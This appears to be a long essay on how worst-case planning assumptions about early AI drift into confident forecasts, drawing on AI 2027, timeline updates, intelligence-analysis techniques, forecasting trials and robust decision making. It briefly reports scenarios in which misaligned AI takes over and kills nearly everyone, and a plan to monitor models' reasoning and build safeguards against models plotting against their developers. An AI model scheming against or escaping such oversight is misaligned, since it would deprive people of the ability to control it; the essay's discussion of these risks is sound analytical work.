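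### What the authors meant by 2027

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI systems automate coding in early 2027 and then take over AI research. By December they are superintelligent, meaning far better than the best people at every cognitive task. In one ending, companies keep racing and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the companies slow down for a few months and things turn out well.

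*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes its scenario as a "best guess" that aims for "predictive accuracy", but also as "one of many possible futures". Its website describes it as "A research-backed AI scenario forecast." In Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander suggested thinking of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", since he and others on the team expected AI to take longer than Kokotajlo did. Kokotajlo, the lead author, thus considered 2027 the most likely year, but Alexander's description implies only about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that fast.

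Anyone who called *AI 2027* a forecast therefore had good grounds. The mistake was to treat it as a confident one.

By publication, Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028. The scenario also kept its earlier year partly because moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, as co-author Eli Lifland explained in AXRP's episode *50* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast. Alexander had admitted this at the time, so it is only weak evidence of drift, but it shows how a detailed scenario can stay the same after the estimate behind it changes.

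Lifland also said that he and his coauthors chose what they thought most likely for the main points, but had to fill in details they knew were improbable. He recalled giving the particular goals of the story's AI a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. Choosing the most likely event every month would have made the story too dull to be realistic. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance each month, the best guess for any one month is that it won't happen, but the chance of at least one in five years is 1 − 0.97⁶⁰, or about 84%. A realistic story therefore has to include some surprises, which readers can easily mistake for predictions.

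### What readers made of it

In May 2025 the *New York Times* published Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". The business magazine *Inc.* went further and reported in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. This is strong evidence of drift, because the article presented one ending of a scenario as a definite prediction. It also misreported the scenario, in which nobody dies until well after 2027.

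Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It complained that *Inc.*, the *Guardian* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied that the authors were confident about 2027. Several outlets had also compared the authors' old mode with a newer median or a similar figure, which can make a forecast seem to have changed when it hasn't. The imaginary forecaster with a mode of two years and a median of four would seem to have added two years if a reporter quoted the mode in one article and the median in the next.

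Kokotajlo had changed his forecast, but by less than the headlines suggested. His median date for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which the project defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, had moved from 2028 to December 2030. *Inc.* contrasted 2027 with a new date of 2034, which it gave for superintelligence.

AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame. It had not displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently. Its website also showed Lifland's settings by default, and some reporters took them for Kokotajlo's. The authors had already added a note to the scenario in November 2025, about two months before the articles came out, explaining that 2027 was their most likely year and that their medians were later.

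The *Guardian* story, which the Irish Examiner reprinted as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, correctly called *AI 2027* a scenario and correctly reported that Kokotajlo now expected progress to take longer. But a reader who learns only that an expert has "rolled back his timeline for AI doom" will probably assume he was fairly sure of the earlier date.

The authors picked these articles because they were wrong, so the articles don't show how often journalists made the mistake or what readers believed. There is even less evidence about officials. The newsletter Faster, Please! reports that Vice President JD Vance told Douthat he had read *AI 2027*. That shows the scenario reached a senior official, but someone can read it without taking it for a confident forecast.

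A more telling example comes from an admirer who knew *AI 2027* well. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a long post about the same team's next scenario, praises the accuracy of *AI 2027* and then says that its default scenario "lays out what the authors expect to happen", in which "we all die". Lifland told AXRP that he put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%, and that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. They thought the race ending more likely than the slowdown ending, but they didn't clearly expect extinction even if AI took over. The post may just be loosely worded.

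Some readers also took the scenario for advice. *AI 2027* says it is "not a recommendation or exhortation", but one critic's impression, given in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, is that people broadly received it as a recommendation anyway.

The next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, was meant as advice and ran into the opposite problem. It describes the United States and China agreeing to slow AI down, and many readers had trouble telling its goals from its predictions. The researcher Richard Ngo suggested removing the dates so that people would focus on the details. The post replies that critics would then have complained about the missing dates.

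### How the authors' own forecasts moved

The authors spent more than a year working inside their scenario, so their own estimates are a natural place to look for the explanation effect. They have published most of the record:

| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft begun | AGI | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
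| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland wrote the first draft, and his median forecast moved seven years earlier while he worked on the project. He attributes part of this change to evidence, including AI systems' unexpectedly high scores on a test of research engineering. He has forgotten why he moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, but thinks it was at least partly because he was spending time with people who expected AI sooner. In 2021 he had deliberately discounted such people's views because people who expect AI early are more likely to go into AI safety.

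This is the most suggestive sign of drift in an author, but it isn't strong. Colleagues' opinions can be evidence, and Lifland may have had other reasons that he no longer remembers. Kokotajlo worked on the same story and moved slightly the other way. After publication, both men moved their dates later as they corrected their model and progress fell behind the scenario. That should have been harder if writing *AI 2027* had fixed the early date in their minds.

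The forecasts changed direction again in 2026. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that to about 75%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

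The largest change came on 10 November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They use the term roughly to mean automated researchers that a company would choose over the world's best human team working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

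Lifland and colleagues explain the change with an estimate by the evaluation group METR. METR thought Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario on this measure.

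The forecast may be wrong, but it isn't a case of a worst-case assumption drifting into the expected case, because a sceptic can see exactly what to dispute. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speedup factor from 1.3 to 3. *AI 2027* had AI speeding up software progress by a factor of 1.5 by the beginning of 2026, so at the bottom of METR's range reality would be behind the story rather than ahead of it.

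### A condition missing from the title

Lifland and colleagues say in the title of their November post that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, now looks set for 2027. But the probability they give in the text is conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which someone who reads only the title will miss.

In August, AI Futures Project admitted that it had not made clear whether its forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. Its supplementary material implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had assumed that they did not. From then on, its forecasts would assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

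The difference can matter. Suppose a forecaster gives the superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows AI down and a 10% chance if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown has a 25% chance of happening. (These figures are invented.) The overall probability is

(0.75 × 0.60) + (0.25 × 0.10) = 0.475

The arrival is then likely if the stated condition holds, but slightly unlikely overall. Readers can easily overlook the condition because it doesn't sound like an assumption. Those in government may also be able to keep it from holding.

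### A plan with a second premise

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, imagined an AI company telling him that it would build AGI by 2027 and would follow his safety plan as long as the plan didn't delay it by more than three months. He asked what he should tell the company to do.

Hobbhahn set out what he expected year by year, said that these were his median timelines, and asked readers who disagreed only to give them a chance of more than about 10%. Many of his readers saw early AI as a tail scenario worth planning for, and they could use his plan without changing their minds.

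He also listed what he called conservative assumptions: no major breakthroughs in making AI safe, no major international treaties or large new laws in the United States or Britain, and nobody willing to stop racing. His plan therefore concentrates on what companies can do. They should protect their models from theft, keep the models' written reasoning legible so that people can monitor it, and design safeguards that work even if models are plotting against their developers.

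A reader commented that the plan also assumed governments would not react in time. The reader thought this reasonable but pointed out that it excluded much of the work that might make governments react, or react well, such as demonstrating dangerous capabilities, briefing senior policymakers and preparing for emergencies. Other readers added an international treaty to the list. Hobbhahn had stated that he expected no major change in governance, but he hadn't spelled out how many options this assumption removed.

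Suppose, to use invented numbers, that governments have a 10% chance of acting in time, and that if they do, the chance of a good outcome rises by 40 percentage points. A year spent briefing officials raises the 10% to 15%, which adds 0.05 × 40 = 2 points to the chance of a good outcome. A year of technical work adds 1 point, so briefing officials is the better choice. But anyone who assumes that governments won't act has fixed their chance of acting at zero, so briefing officials appears to achieve nothing and the technical work looks better.

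Whether such a premise is conservative depends on the question. A company that wants to know whether its safeguards would be enough without outside help should assume that no help is coming. But for someone choosing between a job in a laboratory and one in a ministry, the same assumption decides the choice before they have compared the two. Hobbhahn gave no probability for government action, so his readers can't tell whether he thought the chance was 5% or 40%. Without that number, readers could drift into treating the assumption as a forecast, but the omission isn't itself an example of that drift.

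### Hedging or betting

In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, Toby Ord raises the possibility that a whole community, not only individual documents, has drifted toward treating early AI as the expected case. A *hedge* gives up some value in the likely case to protect against an unlikely one. Ord thinks governments and academics should hedge more against AI arriving early, by putting somewhat more effort into that case than its probability alone would justify. He believes that people already working on AI risk are hedging strongly, and worries that some have gone further and are "actively betting on it coming early".

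His evidence is that he sees many more pleas for work aimed at very early AI than for work aimed at later AI. He says he isn't sure, because it is hard to know everything people are working on. Pleas are also a poor measure, since people have less reason to plead for work that can wait.

A full list of projects would not answer the question by itself either. Suppose 70 of 100 researchers are preparing for AI to arrive within three years. They may all think this has a 70% chance of happening. Or they may give it a 25% chance, close to the 27% that Kokotajlo gave to AGI by the end of 2028, and be acting on the leverage argument, believing that their work would do far more good if it happened. To find out which is true, someone would have to ask the researchers what they believe.

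Ord's own experience is a better clue than the pleas. He used to think the critical moment for AI was too close for him to write another book, but he now thinks he overestimated that argument. A book needs about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI only about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time, so a book would probably not be too late. He had apparently let an unlikely case rule out a project that made sense in the likely one. But he doesn't report what probability he gave to early AI at the time, so he may just have changed his estimate.

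He also wrote before the forecasts of autumn 2026. If early AI has become more likely since then, some projects that looked like bets when he wrote are now ordinary planning for the expected case.

### Telling drift from revision

To tell drift from honest revision, we can check whether the person gave a probability for a dated event before and after the change, and whether new evidence explains the difference. The November update from Lifland and colleagues meets both conditions, though its forecast could still be wrong.

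Suppose a forecaster moves their median date for AI that matches the best experts in every field from 2036 to 2030, citing AI's rapid progress in mathematics. That progress is new evidence that anyone can examine. A critic could dispute what it shows by objecting that proofs are easier to check than most research, so success in mathematics may not carry over to other fields.

In the Forethought essay, Ord's example of someone who expects AI to arrive late is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Ord notes that Erdil's forecast has moved earlier since 2023, while Kokotajlo's has moved later. Readers would need to know what prompted each change to classify it as revision or drift. Both men could be revising honestly, because people who start from different views can see the same evidence and still disagree.

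Some predictions are too vague for the test. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". A month later he wrote that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would arrive "possibly by 2026 or 2027", and almost certainly by 2030. He may have become less confident, or he may have meant the same thing both times. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* raises a similar question about what probability the company attaches to its prediction, since only some of the company's statements suggest more than 50%.

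The test can also fail to catch drift, because people who have spent months explaining a scenario can easily produce reasons for it. Those reasons count only if the evidence would have been less likely if advanced AI were further away. AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when they chose the numbers for their August model. They tried to choose them before seeing the results, but Lifland had already seen the output of a simpler version. Kokotajlo was struck that three methods gave nearly the same date, but the same few people had chosen the inputs to all three.

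A forecaster's willingness to move their dates in both directions is therefore another useful sign. In 2025, AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier. A forecaster whose dates only move towards the scenario they are working on deserves more suspicion, even if they give a reason for each change.

### Nobody has counted

No one appears to have measured how often AI strategists drift from assuming early AI to expecting it. Ord cites surveys from 2022 and 2023 in which thousands of AI researchers estimated when machines would outperform people at every task. The expected dates became about 30% earlier between the two surveys, but the researchers were not asked what date their own plans assumed.

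A useful survey would ask AI strategists what they plan for, what they expect, and why the two differ if they do, then repeat the questions a year later. Someone with a good leverage argument might plan for 2028 while giving it a 25% chance, and would still give it about 25% a year later if no new evidence had appeared. Someone who had begun to treat the planning assumption as a forecast would give it a higher probability without being able to point to new evidence.

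Researchers could also take a random sample of strategy papers that begin with an assumption and check whether the summaries, news stories and later papers that cite them mention the assumption. The sample would have to include papers that nobody complained about.

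## Tests of techniques for keeping an assumption in view

After the failure over Iraq, US intelligence agencies began to use *structured analytic techniques* much more. These are step-by-step procedures for setting out reasoning so that analysts and their colleagues can question it. Several deal with assumptions, and anyone writing about AI strategy could borrow them, but the agencies adopted them with little testing, and trials so far have had mixed results.

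### Checking assumptions and asking "what if"

The *key assumptions check* is the most direct remedy for a missing premise. Analysts who follow the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a manual from 2009, take four steps:

1. Write down the current conclusion.
2. List every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the conclusion to hold.
3. Ask why each premise must be true and whether it would hold in all conditions.
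4. Keep only the premises the conclusion can't do without, and work out what information would undermine them.

If officials at the science ministry did this with the adviser's memo after someone had cut its first line, the second step should lead them back to S, the assumption that AI can automate AI research by the end of next year. They might also find premises the adviser never wrote down, such as that the ministry could hire emergency staff quickly enough for them to help.

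*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes a CIA paper that checked four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment. For each assumption, the paper covered the evidence on both sides, what would follow if it was mistaken, and whether it had once been true but no longer was. Artner and his co-authors admired the paper but thought it probably wouldn't suit a senior official who wanted a single most likely outcome, and that official is also the reader most likely to see only a summary.

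In *what-if analysis*, analysts assume that an event has already happened and work backwards to explain how. Huber (2025), writing for the US Army War College, uses it to consider carfentanil, an extremely strong opioid, as a weapon of mass destruction. The method directs attention to the signs that would come before an attack instead of to its consequences. *High-impact/low-probability analysis* is similar, but analysts begin with an event they consider unlikely and very damaging. They map plausible routes to it, list warning signs for each and look for ways to prevent it.

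What-if analysis asks analysts to explain an assumed outcome, which could make that outcome seem more likely to them (the explanation effect) unless they also explain a plausible rival outcome. Its supporters nevertheless value it as a way to escape bias.

A further problem for readers is that what-if papers usually omit the probability of the event. Artner and colleagues found one in which analysts from several US agencies examined how a harmful event might come about and, in keeping with the method, didn't assess how likely it was. Many scenario specialists outside government defend this practice, arguing that probabilities draw attention away from futures that seem less likely but are still plausible. Analysts inside the agencies are divided. When a paper omits the probability, readers may supply their own, as many users of RCP8.5 did.

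### The rules in Directive 203

US analysts also have to follow written rules on uncertainty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, set them out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument". Analysts should state an assumption when their argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information. They should explain what it would mean for their conclusions if the assumption were wrong and, where appropriate, name observations that would change those conclusions.

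Analysts also have to explain how a major judgment differs from the one in earlier papers and what new information or reasoning led to the change. This rule addresses a problem very close to drift. An agency that moved from "Iraq may have chemical weapons" to "Iraq has chemical weapons" would have to say what it had learned in between.

For probabilities, analysts must choose their words from one of two matching lists:

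| First list | Second list | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

They must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. The likelihood describes the event, while the confidence level describes how well supported the judgment is. The adviser could put S at 10% and have low confidence in that figure because there was little evidence. Someone who read "we have low confidence that S is unlikely" might think the adviser expected S to happen. According to the National Intelligence University, the agencies have struggled to apply the rules on confidence because the directive didn't define the levels.

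The directive requires analysts to put a clear main message at the start of a paper and to state the assumptions on which it depends, but it doesn't require them to do both in the same place. An analyst could follow every rule and still leave the crucial assumption until later in the paper, where someone who reads only the summary would miss it.

### Training people to forecast

The largest trials tested whether training makes people better forecasters, which is related to keeping an assumption in view but not the same. From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran forecasting tournaments between university teams. One team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to different kinds of training.

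*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the tournament's first two years, which included 199 questions about world events. In the first year, some volunteers received *probability training*. They learned to start with how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Others received *scenario training*, in which they learned to imagine more futures, use decision trees and make sure that the probabilities of competing outcomes didn't add up to more than 100%. A third group received neither. Each kind of training took about 45 minutes.

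The researchers measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. If someone gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, the score is

(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

If the predicted event doesn't happen, the score is 1.62. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions gets 0.5. In the first year, people with probability training did better than people with scenario training, who did better than people with neither.

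*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers all four years of the project. From the second year, the researchers combined the two kinds of training in one module and later added lessons on politics. The training never took more than about an hour.

| Year and training | Score without training | Score with training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
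| 1, scenario | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2, combined | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3, expanded | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4, expanded | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 6% to 11%, slightly below the second-year result. Chang and his co-authors also found no difference between probability and scenario training in the first year, whereas Mellers and her co-authors did. The two papers analysed different groups. Chang's first-year comparison covered 384 people who had each answered more than 30 questions, while Mellers's earlier paper covered nearly 1,600 people, some of whom worked in teams or could see other people's forecasts. So it is unclear which kind of training works better, but in both analyses people with either kind forecast better than people with none.

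Scenario training is more relevant here because it resembled what the intelligence agencies already taught and because two of its five principles were about exploring assumptions. But volunteers learned all five together, so the improvement may have come from the other three. Most of the questions were about whether an event would happen by a certain date. A few were conditional, but the published averages combine them with the rest, so they don't show whether the training helps people remember that a memo began with an assumption.

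Chang and colleagues have some evidence about which lessons helped. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principle they had used for a forecast, and forecasts based on comparison with similar past events were more accurate than others. People chose when to tick the box, so this may partly reflect which questions and forecasters were involved. The researchers also point out that US analysts apparently never considered such a comparison for Iraq. By their count, 26 of 194 countries, or 13%, had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. That would have been too low a starting point, because Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, but analysts who wrote it down would have had to explain why their own figure was so much higher.

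It takes many forecasts to judge a method, because a sensible estimate can score badly on a single question. In one case, forecasters had to estimate the chance that a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill someone by the end of 2011. The best of them began at about 20%, in line with past experience, and lowered their estimates as the months passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone. Similarly, if S came true, a ministry that had given it 10% would look foolish even if 10% had been sensible.

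### Trials of structured techniques

For their 2016 report, Artner and colleagues reviewed 63 intelligence papers from 2013 and 2014. Eighteen explicitly used a structured technique, and only the CIA paper with the four assumptions was built around an assumptions check. The reviewers thought that the papers using techniques considered a wider range of outcomes, and that the few with assumptions checks separated assumptions from judgments particularly clearly. But this was their own opinion, and they could see which methods each paper used. The analysts who used the techniques may also have been better analysts or had more time. Artner and colleagues called the work a pilot study and didn't claim that it represented all intelligence papers.

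The earlier studies they list show little agreement. In a 2000 study, structured testing of hypotheses markedly improved analysts' accuracy in one experiment and had little effect in another. Several studies found that appointing a devil's advocate doesn't necessarily make a group rethink its assumptions, and sometimes makes people more confident in the view they already prefer. That is discouraging, since the CIA added devil's advocate reviews to its national estimates after Iraq.

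A more rigorous trial tested the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, one of the best-known techniques. Analysts draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. They mark where the evidence conflicts with a hypothesis and choose the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. They then check how much the conclusion depends on their assumptions and list future observations that could change it.

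In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to learn and use the method or to work without it. Everyone had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew how large each tribe was and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a particular language, were in each. The correct answer was the Conda, with a probability of 46%.

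| What the analysts did | With the method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 12% | 52% |

The second row is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants authors to examine their premises. Asking for the check made a large difference, although ten of the 25 trained analysts still left it out. But the method didn't noticeably improve their answers, probably partly because it has no step for using the tribes' sizes, so most of the trained analysts ignored them. The same mistake in the ministry's case would be to examine every report about S in detail and forget that S started at 10%.

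Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, found that analysts using the method in the same experiment gave probabilities that were less consistent with one another and marginally less accurate.

With about 25 people in each group, the trial was too small to rule out an effect on correct answers of roughly 25 percentage points in either direction. The task was also much tidier than real intelligence work. Dhami and her co-authors think the method would do no better on harder problems, but it might, because everyone in the experiment received a complete list of hypotheses, and the method is partly meant to help analysts think of ones they have missed. The trial tested only one technique, so it doesn't show that a key assumptions check would fail.

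### Words and numbers

Even if a summary includes the probability, the reader may misunderstand it. According to the CIA's *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, an analyst who calls an event unlikely usually means the odds are roughly three to one against it. This is about a 25% chance, which is high if the event is a disaster.

David Budescu and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from IPCC climate reports. On average, readers took the probability words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they read phrases such as "very unlikely" as more likely than they should have. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when a numerical range appeared beside the words.

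Where the number appears also matters. In a 2019 online experiment, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues gave 924 people statements that used the terms in Directive 203. People's interpretations matched the official meanings 32% of the time when the statements contained only words, and 66% of the time when the range followed the term in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Putting the ranges in a pop-up note or a separate table didn't help much. Putting the probability of S in an appendix would probably work just as poorly.

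Even a correctly understood word can be too vague for a decision. "Very unlikely" covers anything from 5% to 20%, including the adviser's 10%. That range includes the 7% threshold between steady institution-building and the mixed plan, so an official who knew only that S was very unlikely couldn't tell which to choose.

### What happens after the summary

The researchers in all these trials measured how well people forecast events, solved problems or understood sentences in front of them. None followed a premise from a full paper to its summary and then to someone who read only the summary. Doubts about Iraq's weapons disappeared along that route. A technique that helps an adviser reason well might not help a minister who reads two sentences a month later. Artner and colleagues also left open whether readers of intelligence think the techniques improve it, and whether the techniques make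 warnings or judgments more accurate.

Researchers could test this by writing two versions of the adviser's memo, one with the premise only in the first line and one with the premise and its probability beside every recommendation. Some participants would each summarise one version in 100 words, and others would read only the summaries. A week later, the researchers would ask those readers how likely S was and what the ministry should do. If the second version worked, more of its summaries would mention the premise, and more of their readers would put the probability of S close to 10%.

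### Restoring the premise to a memo

Suppose the adviser wrote the memo on 2 June 2025, so that "the end of next year" meant the end of 2026. By the time it reached the minister, it had shrunk to this:

> The ministry should stop funding five-year doctorates and put its whole budget into emergency preparation for AI. There is an 80% chance that a government will take control of a leading AI company within three years.

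With the ministry's invented figures, a complete version might read:

> If AI can automate AI research by 31 December 2026, the ministry's best option is to put its whole budget into emergency preparation. On 2 June 2025 we put the chance that this assumption is true at 10%, so for now we recommend keeping most doctoral funding and adding a small emergency team instead. If the assumption is false, full emergency preparation would be 20 points worse than doing nothing, and our recommended plan would be 11 points better than doing nothing. We would switch to full emergency preparation if the chance rose above about 44%. We would expect that to happen if an independent evaluator confirmed that AI systems at a leading company had completed several research projects without human help, which we think is about eight times as likely to be observed if the assumption is true as if it is false. The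 chance of a government takeover within three years is 80% if the assumption is true and about 12.5% overall.

Restoring the premise has changed the advice from the crash programme to the mixed plan.

The argument for putting the premise in the same sentence as the advice rests mainly on the history of RCP8.5 and of the estimates of Iraq's chemical weapons. In both cases, people repeated a conclusion without its premise. It is only a reasonable guess that people would be more likely to keep the premise if the sentence began with "if".

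Wintle's and Budescu's experiments support including the *number*. There is also some experimental support for including the overall chance of a takeover, because participants in the lake experiments largely ignored the less likely snail unless they had all the probabilities.

The evidence for dating the estimate is weaker. Mellers and colleagues found that when forecasters said they were 100% sure, they were right about 70% of the time early in a question's life and about 90% of the time near its end. They attributed this overconfidence to a failure to update. The project's best forecasters, who worked together in special teams in the second year, made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Frequent updating may not have made them accurate, but an official reading the memo in late 2026 should at least be able to see that the 10% is 18 months old.

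ODNI requires analysts to explain what follows if an assumption is wrong, but that doesn't show the explanation helps. The best support for stating the *value of the advice if S is false* is the careers-book experiment, in which people who could compare the outcomes usually picked the compromise when it was best.

The *44% threshold* rests on reasoning alone, and it is only as good as the values in the ministry's table. It is useful because a minister who disagrees with the adviser's 10% can see whether the disagreement matters. For example, a minister who thinks the chance is 25% should still choose the mixed plan.

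The adviser can also calculate how strong an *observation* must be to change the advice. Raising the probability of S from 10% to 44% takes evidence about seven times as likely to appear if S is true as if it is false. Evidence eight times as likely would move the odds from 1:9 to 8:9, or 47%.

Authors need to say whether an observation would support or undermine their conclusion. The trained analysts in Dhami's trial listed 68 future observations to watch for, and 27 of these could have done either, depending on the circumstances. The trial didn't test whether naming observations in advance makes people change their minds sooner when one occurs.

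The complete version is several times as long as the one that reached the minister, so someone will probably shorten it again. The adviser could do that first and put the result at the top:

> Keep most doctoral funding and add a small emergency team, unless the chance that AI can automate AI research by the end of 2026 (estimated at 10% in June 2025) rises above 44%.

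## Choosing actions that hold up across scenarios

Even the shortest version of the memo depends on the adviser's 10% estimate. A minister who doesn't trust that number might look for a *robust action*, one that does acceptably well in many scenarios even if it is best in none. The ministry's mixed plan is an example. The best-known methods for finding robust actions come from military planning and water management, where people often have to commit money decades before they know the outcome.

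### Looking for the premise that would sink a plan

*Assumption-based planning* begins with a plan that somebody has already written. James Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a book from 2002, explains the method, which he helped to develop at RAND, using a plan for a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio:

1. List the plan's assumptions, including the unstated ones. The guest is free on Friday and likes seafood, the car will start, and it won't rain.
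2. Pick out the assumptions that are both *load-bearing*, meaning that the plan fails without them, and *vulnerable*, meaning that events could overturn them.
3. Choose *signposts*, which are signs that an assumption is failing. A forecast of rain on Friday morning is one.
4. Take *shaping actions*, which make an assumption more likely to hold, such as having the car repaired.
5. Take *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure, such as asking a neighbour today whether their car would be free on Friday.

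The CIA's key assumptions check covers the first two steps and part of the third, but Dewar's method also produces actions. If the ministry applied Dewar's method to the plan for steady institution-building, it would find that the plan assumes AI won't automate AI research before today's doctoral students finish. The small emergency team in the mixed plan is a hedging action in case that assumption fails. A shaping action would be harder to find, because a science ministry can do little on its own to slow AI down.

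Dewar also describes something close to drift, in which an organisation carries out a successful plan and forgets the assumptions that made it work. The assumptions disappear into its routines, or nobody can challenge them because everyone accepts them. He therefore recommends revisiting assumptions even when a plan is succeeding. This might have helped the British officials who kept listing plague as a possible Iraqi weapon until 2003.

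Dewar's evidence comes from his own clients. In 1987 he and his colleagues noticed that a proposed US military doctrine assumed an American lead in long-range weapons, and the military changed the doctrine in response. In late 2000 they told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company seemed to be assuming the economic boom would continue. The market fell before the company had fully considered the alternative. Dewar admits that it is hard to measure how many surprises the method has prevented, and we can't tell from stories its inventor chose how often it finds nothing useful.

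### Thousands of futures for one river

In *robust decision making*, which Robert Lempert and others developed at RAND, analysts use computers to search for the conditions that would break a plan. The aim, according to Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, is to make better decisions rather than better predictions. Most decision analysts first try to agree on how likely each future is and then rank the options. Lempert and his colleagues start with an option and ask when it would fail:

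1. The people involved agree on their goals, their options, what they are uncertain about and a computer model that connects these things.
2. Analysts run one plan through the model in hundreds or thousands of different futures.
3. They use statistical software to find the conditions that best separate the futures in which the plan fails from those in which it succeeds.
4. They change the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again, along with any rival plans.
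5. They plot how well each plan does against the probability of the dangerous conditions, and the people involved choose.

The third step is called *scenario discovery*. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, define a scenario in this method as a set of futures in which a proposed policy misses its goals. The worst case is therefore a result of the analysis, whereas the adviser's memo began with one. Analysts bring probability back in the last step, which the review *Adapt or Perish* includes in its outline of the method.

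One of the most extensive applications concerned the Colorado River, which supplies water to nearly 40 million people. In 2010 seven US states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that helps manage the river, began to study whether the river could meet demand until 2060. They took possible sequences of river flow from historical records, climate models and evidence about ancient climates. They combined these with six scenarios for demand and two for how the dams would operate, which gave 23,508 possible futures.

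The analysts first tested the existing way of managing the river. One of its goals was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above an elevation of 1,000 feet. Using the software, they found that the system was vulnerable when the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres.) Such conditions had already occurred in the historical record, so planners had reason to take them seriously.

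The study then tested four packages of measures such as water recycling, desalination and conservation. In the simulations, managers added measures only when reservoir levels or recent river flows fell below set values. In futures with a declining water supply, the two packages that protected Lake Mead best cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A package chosen for its environmental benefits protected the lake less well, but its cost varied less, from $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion.

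In a 2015 follow-up, Bloom compared plans like these with two fixed ones. Carrying on as before did badly in dry futures, and building everything at once did badly in wet ones. Plans that responded to conditions did reasonably well in both, although some spent too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. The states and the bureau then developed the measures that people were least likely to regret.

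### Agreeing in advance when to change course

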